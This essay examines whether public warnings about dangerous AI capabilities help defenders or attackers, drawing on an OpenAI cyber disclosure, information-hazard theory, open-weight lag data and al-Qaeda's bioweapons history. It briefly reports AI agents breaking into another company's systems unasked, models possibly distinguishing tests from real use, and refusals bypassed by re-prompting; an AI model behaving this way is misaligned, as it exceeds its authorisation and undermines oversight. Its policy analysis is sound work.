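# Does Warning the Public of a Dangerous Capability Help Society Prepare for Misuse?

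## What is being asked, and who disagrees

An advance warning is a statement, made before a dangerous capability is widely available, that the capability exists or soon will, and that people could misuse it. Developers of artificial intelligence now issue such warnings about their own products. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide whether to issue one after its staff spent a few days testing Astra, an unreleased model, and concluded that they could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The company could have kept the finding to itself or told only the government and the firms whose software was at risk, but it chose to tell the public. Its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), defined the danger, listed new security controls and justified the disclosure in one sentence, saying the company thought it important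 to be transparent with the public and with people who work on safety and security.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal. A hospital's security team that read the August notice learned that it might soon face faster and more frequent attacks, but a criminal who read it learned that models of this kind were worth getting hold of. Whether society ends up safer depends on how they each respond.

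A capability here means something that people can make a technology do, such as finding exploitable software flaws without human help. Misuse is the deliberate use of a capability to cause harm. This definition excludes accidents and cases where AI systems break into computers without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse more broadly to include any use of AI that violates laws and democratic values, such as censorship and personalized propaganda.

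### What a warning contains, and who receives it

A developer that decides to warn others about a dangerous capability must also decide how much to disclose. There are four levels of disclosure, from the fact that the capability exists to the working tool. With Astra, fuller disclosures went to fewer people.

| Content | What the audience gets | Who was to get it in Astra's case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can, or may soon, do something dangerous | Everyone, on August 7 |
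| Strength | Test scores and the kinds of target it defeated | Everyone, on September 1 |
| Method | Particular flaws and the way to exploit them | The software's maintainers, for two flaws |
| Tool | The model with its most advanced cyber capabilities | A small group of testers first |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the test scores and moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm statement that the model had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently discovered flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI disclosed that they existed and said it was passing the details to the maintainers.

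A warning can go to specific defenders who can repair a particular weakness or block a particular attack, to governments, or to everyone. Each audience can be told different things at different times. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the model's release. Warning everyone also informs attackers. A private message to maintainers can avoid this, but it leaves everyone else unprepared.

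To warn, in the strict sense, is to tell the public only that a capability exists and how strong it is. Arguments about whether to warn often turn into arguments about whether to publish the technique or release the tool, which carry quite different risks. Someone who learns only that a model can break into browsers still has to obtain such a model or work out the technique. Someone who is given the technique can skip that work, and someone who is given the tool may not even need to understand the technique.

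### Information hazard and attention hazard

Even a warning that stops there can help an attacker. The usual term for this risk is an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. For example, a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home can rob it more easily. False information can also do damage, but it falls outside the definition, so the harm from an exaggerated warning is a separate problem.

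Bostrom distinguished hazards by the kind of information that spreads. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, create a data hazard. A general idea can be dangerous even without such data, and he called this an idea hazard. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that such a bomb works makes it more likely that somebody else will try to build one.

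An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea, even one that has been in print for years. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must find out which of them best serves his goals. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viruses, he may infer that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Warnings therefore become more useful to an enemy as defenders identify their worst weaknesses more accurately.

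A developer can avoid most data hazards by withholding methods, but every public warning carries some attention hazard because it draws attention to the danger. Bostrom catalogued these harms but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of open information. He also saw a danger in secrecy, because an adversary who notices that his enemy is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

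### The case for sharing what is known

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument on the other side in connection with ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that publishing the tests and their results significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment and speeds up the technology. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on precautions. Debates about how well a laboratory should guard its models, for instance, depend on how much harm a stolen model could do. Governments also need to know about dangerous capabilities to respond to them. Even a developer that tries to be careful can fail, for example by assuming that a model cannot tell a test from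 the real world.

He weighed this against the harm from accelerating AI progress, which he tried to quantify. Suppose that greater interest in AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps) brings progress forward by one day. This uses up some of the easy improvements, which slows progress later and gives back perhaps half a day, though he was open to estimates from zero to 0.9. He guessed that a day later on, with powerful systems to study and governments paying attention, is worth about twice as much as a day now. The half day gained later would then roughly offset the day lost now, but if no time is gained back, nothing offsets the loss. For information about capabilities in general, his "wild guess" was that the benefits are 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from acceleration.

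Christiano conceded that better information can attract money and inspire researchers, and he did not claim that his post was a complete or convincing argument. He agreed that small groups should not act alone against the consensus on a risk, and said he would become more sceptical of sharing if a majority in some relevant community opposed it. He also acknowledged that it might look suspicious for so many considerations to point the same way. ARC Evals was more cautious than Christiano. It had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without giving transcripts or details of the agents, and he thought it should eventually be considerably more open.

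His ratio does not transfer to misuse. Christiano was writing mostly about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, and the harm he counted was faster AI progress, not better-informed criminals. When the concern is misuse, one of his reasons may even be a reason against publicity. He argued that publicity mainly informs people outside the field, because those who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do. Informing legislators is useful, but many attackers are also outside the field.

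### Letting society meet the technology gradually

OpenAI has long argued that people adapt to AI by living with it. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed deploying successively more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and argues that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. OpenAI says this approach makes sense if progress is continuous, because each release then yields lessons for the next. If AGI were to arrive in one jump, it says, the right course would be to treat today's systems with outsized caution, as it did when it at first withheld its text generator GPT-2.

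Releasing a model alerts the public more vividly than any announcement, but it does so by giving people the tool. Attackers can get access on the same day as defenders, so society gains experience without a head start. Release therefore suits harms that are individually small and leave room for recovery, such as a new style of phishing message, much better than it suits a capability whose first serious misuse could be a disaster. OpenAI allowed for such cases, writing that where risks become unacceptable, it might limit a model to trusted users or release something the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

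Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and of leaning towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Astra suggests that the practice has since moved some way from the theory, because OpenAI warned first, delayed parts of the work and planned to restrict the most dangerous functions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still defended the principle that September, writing in a post quoted by the blogger Manton Reece that the world needs to understand "how models perform in the real world." Reece (2026), in *Astra*, added as his own reason that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, will keep advancing whatever the leading laboratories do. If he is right, holding a model back gains only limited time, which strengthens the case for using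 that time to prepare people.

### The worry that warnings advertise

The fear of attention hazard is strongest in biosecurity, the field concerned with preventing disease outbreaks, including deliberate ones. Bostrom's own example of viral weapons comes from this field, and an al-Qaeda memo on biological weapons is a historical case. The reason is that a software company can send a fix to millions of machines, but nobody can do that for human bodies, so attackers may have a good idea long before defenders can counter it. People who reason this way tend to favour telling a few defenders and saying little in public. Bostrom even allowed that studying some risks could do more harm than good, though he added that one likes to believe the balance is favourable.

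The argument holds only if some attackers would not have found the idea alone. A state weapons programme with its own biologists probably learns little from a newspaper. An isolated amateur might learn where to start, but is the least able to act on it. The worry is strongest for groups in between, which are competent enough to follow a lead but not yet looking in the right place. The two camps can reasonably disagree about how many such groups exist.

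### The charge of marketing

Other critics doubt the people who issue the warnings. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that talk of catastrophe helps sell AI because investors and customers want the most powerful technology. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and insisted that his own warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio thought that even a sincere and correct warning can work as advertising, and he did not accuse Coxon of lying.

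Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes the more specific complaint that OpenAI told a frightening story about GPT-4 without mentioning the prompts and interventions that humans had supplied. A reader would think the model had been more independent than it was. The story appeared in GPT-4's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, failures and safety problems.

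Rivals and officials make the accusation too. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that Altman called Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Mythos model on security grounds "fear-based marketing", and that OpenAI soon afterwards restricted a security tool of its own. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to bend regulation in its own favour (quoted in Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

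The commercial interest is real. Fortune (2026) reported in its coverage of Astra that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and a company in that business gains when customers fear attacks. It is less clear that fear helps AI companies in general. Fast Company doubted that gloom was a winning brand strategy, citing an NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said that the risks of AI outweigh its worth. A commercial motive also does not show that a warning is false. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* is as suspicious as any of these pieces, yet its columnist still found Anthropic's evidence about Mythos "unsettling". The charge does give outsiders good reason to want more than a company's word, such as an independent test or a list of flaws that the maintainers confirm. Everyone is also worse off when people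 mistake a true warning for advertising, because those people will not prepare.

### From warning to outcome

These disagreements concern different steps between a warning and its effect. Defenders and attackers may not hear the warning, or may not believe it. Some of those who do will act on it. Defenders repair systems, watch for attacks or change the law, while attackers drop one plan and take up another. The outcome is the harm that follows, compared with the harm that would have followed without the warning. Christiano's case depends on defenders acting once they know. Attention hazard arises when attackers hear the warning, and the suspicion of marketing affects whether defenders believe it. A warning can reach millions of people and change nothing if none of them can repair the weakness. Even one that reaches very few people can do harm if the one person who acts on it is an attacker.

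## How a warning gives defenders time

A warning helps defenders only if they hear it before attackers can use the capability. With AI, defenders usually have some time, because new capabilities tend to appear first at the few companies that can afford the largest models and reach everyone else later, as the cost of reproducing them falls. A warning can do more good the longer this delay lasts and the more defenders can get done during it.

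### Why capabilities start with a few developers and then spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained the delay with a simple model of what it costs to train an AI system. A developer spends a sum i on compute, the chips and computing time that training requires. The price of hardware determines how many calculations the money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance those calculations produce, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Engineers keep improving both the hardware and the algorithms, so the same sum buys a better system each year.

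The cost of training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The computation that AI chips provide per dollar had been doubling about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for this task every nine months. Together, those two rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 160 in four years, which is close to the actual fall.

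Each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The performance effect helps the biggest spenders too, so they can move on to new capabilities while everyone else is reaching the old ones.

Their example has three developers: a company that spends heavily to build the best models, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Each keeps its spending constant. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. The large company can after one round of improvements, the smaller company after two, and the individual after three. By then the large company has a much better model, perhaps with a new dangerous capability Y. If X is the ability to break into hospital networks, hospitals have two rounds after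 the large company gets X to prepare for the individual, but only one to prepare for the smaller company.

The actual interval can be longer or shorter than this. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep many of their algorithmic advances secret, which extends their lead. But a thief could copy a model, and a developer that publishes a model's parameters gives everyone the model's capabilities at once and cannot withdraw them. The lead also shrinks once models become about as good at a task as they can usefully be. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer now has almost no advantage at that task.

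Some dangerous capabilities may not start with large developers. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. When a capability needs little computation from the beginning, the leading companies may have no head start in which to warn others.

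### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people learn what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when attackers can do it. She offered the idea as an alternative to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into the models.

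Toner shared their fear of catastrophic attacks but thought the policy would fail because it aims at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how close anyone is to AGI has what she called a frontier target. It can watch the largest training runs, which need so many chips that only a few companies can carry them out. A government that wants to stop anyone from using AI to hack the power grid has a fixed-capability target, and the cost of reaching that capability keeps falling. She asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

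She estimated that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done by a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. The interval may be shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in its collection of findings *Open-weight models* that, as of August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year or less.

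Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, for example by holding back open releases for some months. Toner supports this kind of limited delay. Researchers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting the capability earlier. Toner praised uplift trials, in which AI companies test how much their models help people with a task such as making a biological weapon. She thought the forecast for models that help novices make known pathogens was already clear enough that society should start preparing.

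A public warning lets defenders start preparing sooner, though it doesn't delay attackers. If a company discovers a capability in January, says nothing until March, and attackers have it by May, defenders get two months to prepare instead of four. A company can give defenders more time by warning before it is certain, as OpenAI did with Astra, but then it is more likely to be wrong.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggested teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect and helping them rework their security. She also wanted developers to build the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers could get similar models, and governments to plan for recovery from major attacks. For biology, her suggestions included screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many strains.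 Many of these measures do not require AI. She called her suggestions a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

Toner conceded that all this might not be enough. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Infrastructure operators might find their systems extremely hard to overhaul. Someone might also invent a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. That would be especially bad for a strategy based on warnings, because the buffer could be over before anyone knew there was something to announce.

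### What defenders can do with the time

Repairing the weakness an attacker would use is only one way to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Developers and regulators can intervene in the first two steps by changing what gets built or who can use it. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes development and spread as given and reduces the damage that follows. People can avoid the harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects.

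| Response | Phishing emails aimed at company secrets | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make the attempt harder or more costly | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Cooperate across borders to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defend: make the attempt fail | Train staff, flag suspicious messages and limit access to sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair flaws, and share information about attacks |
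| Remedy: limit the damage if it succeeds | Plant false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

These responses need different amounts of information. A software maintainer has to know where a flaw is to repair it, and a public warning that withholds methods will not reveal that. But a hospital can rehearse working without its computers after learning only that attacks are likely to become more frequent. Remedies are therefore well suited to public warnings, and they are also useful to organisations that cannot replace their old systems before the buffer ends.

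Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose responses, carry them out, and measure whether they work. Early information makes the assessment more accurate and leaves more time for the other steps. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread. Carrying out a response can take far longer than choosing it. After people widely understood the harm from smoking, decades passed before society acted to reduce it. Organisations may also fail to use the time they have because they lack money or skill, disagree about what to do, or depend on other countries to act too.

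### Resilience or restriction

If a capability will spread within months whatever governments do, preparing for it might work better than trying to contain it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable risks could justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling models that are too dangerous.

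Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not commit the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They want stronger reasons for such measures but do not rule them out. They point out that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive and worked as well as it did because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would eventually have to control open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on those controls would have little else to protect it.

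They prefer resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main precedent is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match, and defenders have used them to make software safer. Defenders had an advantage because they could examine their own systems more closely than outsiders. The transition was still painful. Early in the internet's history, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

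The precedent is most reassuring for organisations that can run such tools and act on the results. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They want public money for testing those systems and rewards for experts who report flaws in them. They admit that governments have neglected this work, partly because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which is much harder than issuing an order to a few AI companies.

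Timing is a difficulty for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. They believe that restrictions can gain a few months at most, but rebuilding the defences of every hospital and school would presumably take years, so most of that work would have to begin before any particular warning. They see some value in short delays, and write that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well.

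### How long the buffer is now

Researchers estimate the buffer by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. Once a capability appears in an open-weight model, attackers can remove the model's safeguards and use the capability unobserved. A four-month lag means today's best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed model did four months ago.

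In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, so by this measure the gap had not closed. The gap had been wider in 2024, when an Epoch report estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

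A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its hacking ability, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested directly. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models released in February. AISI also ran models through a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer such simulations, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

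Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a lag of about 5.7 months, which Lyptus Research derived from a study of 291 tasks. The newest estimate is from October 2026, when Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure does not prove that the gap has widened since July.

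All these figures measure how long open-weight models took to reach a level they have already reached. The next advance may take them more or less time. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar finding for Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July.

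The tests could err in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI, on the other hand, thought it had slightly underestimated open-weight models because it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of them. An attacker who can steal a closed model or get around its safeguards may not need to wait for an open-weight one. For cyber capabilities, defenders can reasonably plan on having 4 to 7 months, but that much time is not guaranteed.

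When the buffer ends, price may not stop many attackers. One full run of AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with the closed models. With open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. It also occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### How much protection a few months buys

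How much defenders can do in four months depends on how quickly protection spreads. As a simple illustration, suppose that defenders protect half of the vulnerable targets in h months, half of the remainder in the next h months, and so on. After t months the protected share is 1 − 2^(−t/h). The table gives this share for three speeds of defence and three buffer lengths.

| Time to protect half the targets | 2-month buffer | 4-month buffer | 7-month buffer |
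|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, as with software that updates itself | 75% | 94% | 99% |
| 12 months, as with systems that staff must test and update by hand | 11% | 21% | 33% |
| 60 months, as with equipment that owners must replace | 2.3% | 4.5% | 7.8% |

Four months of preparation protects nearly everyone in the first case and hardly anyone in the last, so the value of a warning depends heavily on how fast the defence spreads. Suppose that without a warning, defenders would have noticed the danger two months later and had two months to prepare instead of four. The warning then raises the protected share by 19 percentage points if protecting half the targets takes a month, by 10 points if it takes a year, and by 2 points if it takes five years.

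The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so doubling the buffer has the same effect as halving the time protection takes. If the buffer is four months and it takes a year to protect half the targets, either change raises the share protected from 21% to 37%. Delaying the spread of a model for another four months may require the restrictions that Kapoor and Narayanan dislike. Protecting targets faster requires money and staff, but it will also help against the next capability.

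How fast defenders actually respond is often unknown. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how well countries could cope with AI-related attacks, using indicators such as how quickly people install security updates. When they tried the method on Australia, they could not find a cybersecurity index with useful detailed data. Attackers may adapt much faster than defenders. According to Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

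The formula also favors defenders by assuming that they start work on the day of the warning and continue at a steady rate. In practice, some will start late, and some old machines will never get an update. Protecting 94% of targets may also prevent less than 94% of the harm, because attackers can search for the targets that remain. Defenders can do better than the formula suggests if they protect the most important targets first. Even when full protection takes years, a few months' warning may be enough to secure the few systems whose failure would do the most damage, provided that someone already knows which ones they are.

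## How attackers learn from warnings, and from silence

To do harm with a new capability, a group must notice the idea, believe it is worth trying, obtain the means, and make the attack work. A warning that gives no method mainly affects the first two steps. It can introduce the idea to people who had never considered it and persuade people who had dismissed it to reconsider.

An invented example shows how much the first two steps can matter. Suppose that 100 groups want to cause mass harm. Twenty of them have noticed an idea for an attack and half of those think it worth trying, so ten try. If one in ten of these obtains the means, and one in ten of those with the means succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. Now suppose that, after a warning, 60 groups have noticed the idea and three-quarters of those think it worth trying. Forty-five groups try, and the expected number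 rises to 0.45, although nobody has learned a method.

The increase would be smaller if most groups already knew the idea. If 60 of the 100 were trying before the warning, it could add at most 40 more. Newcomers are also likely to be less able than groups that found the idea for themselves, so fewer of them should succeed. But a group that has become convinced may spend money on the later steps, for instance by hiring an expert it would otherwise never have looked for, as al-Qaeda did in 1999.

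### Zawahiri's message

After American-led forces entered Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, whom an American airstrike killed that November. They contained a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had sent to Atif on April 15, 1999. An article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, quotes the message from Cullison's reporting.

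Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He noted that the enemy had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War. He wrote of al-Qaeda, "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them." In his account, the enemy did this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from materials that were easy to get. He considered the weapons as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against.

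He thought the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed was to find a specialist, but that al-Qaeda should also search on its own. The book had led him to further books and journal articles, and he asked Atif to find someone who could obtain them. The next month the two men started a programme code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Zawahiri did not name the people whose concerns he had noticed. The usual candidate is William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, who appeared on ABC's *This Week* in November 1997 with a five-pound bag of sugar. He said that if the bag held anthrax spores and someone spread them over Washington, half the city would die. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, wrote that "other information" connects Zawahiri's remark to this broadcast, and called Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated.

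The connection is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. The Combating Terrorism Center article qualifies it with "possibly" and relies on Leitenberg's own work, both for the link and for the allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan. Seventeen months passed between the broadcast and the message. Zawahiri also described concerns that the enemy had expressed repeatedly, which fits years of public discussion better than a single television appearance.

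### How the programme failed

Al-Qaeda soon found its specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed. He travelled in Europe in 1999, gathered scientific literature, visited a laboratory and sent back a list of equipment. But he could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and he complained about lack of money. According to Leitenberg, he was also unwilling to do any of the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

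His successor was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. An allied organisation, Jemaah Islamiya, found him for al-Qaeda. He worked at Kandahar until the invasion of October 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory. He then approached a microbiologist in Indonesia about restarting the work, but was refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

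Zawahiri had called an early part of the effort, apparently aimed at a chemical weapon, "wasted effort and money". American officials later disagreed about how far the biological work had gone. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought, and that al-Qaeda might have acquired several agents. Leitenberg was sceptical because the commission cited only classified reports and had itself questioned their reliability. The documents he could read contained no sign that al-Qaeda had ever grown a dangerous culture.

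Harmouch (2025) gives a more alarming account in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*. She writes that Rauf and Sufaat did obtain anthrax strains and that only the American invasion stopped them. She thinks al-Qaeda never carried out such an attack on the United States because intelligence services broke up its laboratories and plots, not because it lacked technical ability. If she is right, the warnings of the 1990s helped start an effort that might have caused mass deaths, whereas on Leitenberg's reading they led the group to pursue a weapon it had no idea how to make.

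It is hard to decide between the two accounts, because the invasion came while Sufaat was still working and nobody can know what he would have achieved with more time. But the documented record favours Leitenberg on the narrower question of what al-Qaeda actually had. The West Point article, which draws on conversations with intelligence officers involved in questioning Rauf and Sufaat, also reports that the group failed to recruit people with access to dangerous cultures.

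### Other reasons for al-Qaeda's interest

George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, explained the group's interest differently. In his memoir, which the Combating Terrorism Center article cites, he wrote that al-Qaeda turned to weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If so, a real attack drew al-Qaeda's attention, one the world's press would have reported whatever American officials said.

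Jamal al-Fadl, a former associate of bin Laden, testified at the trial over the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa that he had helped with an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994. That attempt would predate both Tokyo and Cohen. McCloud and Osborne (2008), in *WMD Terrorism and Bin Laden*, cautioned that his testimony had yet to prove credible. Harmouch treats the purchase as established and puts the price at $1.5 million, which would be several hundred times the starting budget of the programme that followed Zawahiri's message.

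| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo tries to make biological weapons and fails |
| Late 1993 or early 1994 | Al-Qaeda reportedly tries to buy uranium in Sudan |
| March 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo attacks the Tokyo subway with nerve gas |
| November 1997 | Cohen holds up the bag of sugar on television |
| 1998 | Bin Laden calls acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty |
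| April 1999 | Zawahiri writes to Atif |
| May 1999 | Zawahiri and Atif start their programme |

These explanations are compatible to some extent. Al-Qaeda may have wanted a nuclear weapon from the early 1990s and become interested in biological weapons later, when American officials kept mentioning them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* raises the possibility that the biological programme grew out of frustration with the nuclear one. It also describes bin Laden's wish for a deterrent against the United States, a motive that did not come from warnings. On this view, the warnings affected which weapon al-Qaeda tried but did little to make it want one.

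Capable groups can get the idea of using germs as weapons without a public warning from officials. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with money and scientists, was already trying to produce germs in 1990, before the American debate about bioterrorism reached its height.

### Leitenberg's case against alarm

Leitenberg objected to a style of warning more than to any one speaker. He dated this style mainly to 1995–2001, when people routinely said that a biological attack was a matter of when, not whether. Officials and experts treated "bioterrorism" as a single subject and so credited terrorists with abilities that only governments had shown. They said that making such weapons was cheap and easy, although Aum Shinrikyo had tried for years and failed. Leitenberg argued that these inflated predictions were wrong and that they also created interest "in the wrong audiences".

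Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, put this more strongly. He wrote that al-Qaeda's efforts "were specifically provoked" by overheated discussion in the United States, citing Zawahiri's message as evidence. He added that if terrorists ever succeeded with a biological weapon, much of the blame would belong to those who had advertised it.

His view of which part of the warnings appealed to Zawahiri is well supported. The message contains two ideas, that these weapons are terrible and that they are easy to make. The second was false for a group like al-Qaeda, and it directly affects whether an attempt seems worth the money. A warning that described both the danger and the record of failure would have given Zawahiri less reason to start. But officials who want public money for defence have an incentive to leave the failures out.

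Leitenberg's two main claims are in some tension, though. He calls al-Qaeda's biological work "incompetent in the extreme", and in 2009 he saw no sign that the group had resumed it. If he is right, the provocation did little damage in this case. A false claim that biological weapons are easy to make might even protect people, by drawing attackers away from bombs and guns that they know how to use. But the diversion here was trivial, with only a few thousand dollars at stake, and it would be reckless to rely on this effect because a group that starts with a mistaken belief can still learn.

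The belief has lasted. Harmouch describes a 2022 al-Qaeda book by Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a former deputy leader, who told readers that the raw materials for weapons of mass destruction were "not difficult" to get. He advised jihadist groups to place talented young people in leading universities, which is similar to Zawahiri's advice about specialists but would take longer. Al-Qaeda's writers also commented on the economic and social damage of COVID-19, which they could see in rich countries without any official pointing it out.

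### What one message can and cannot prove

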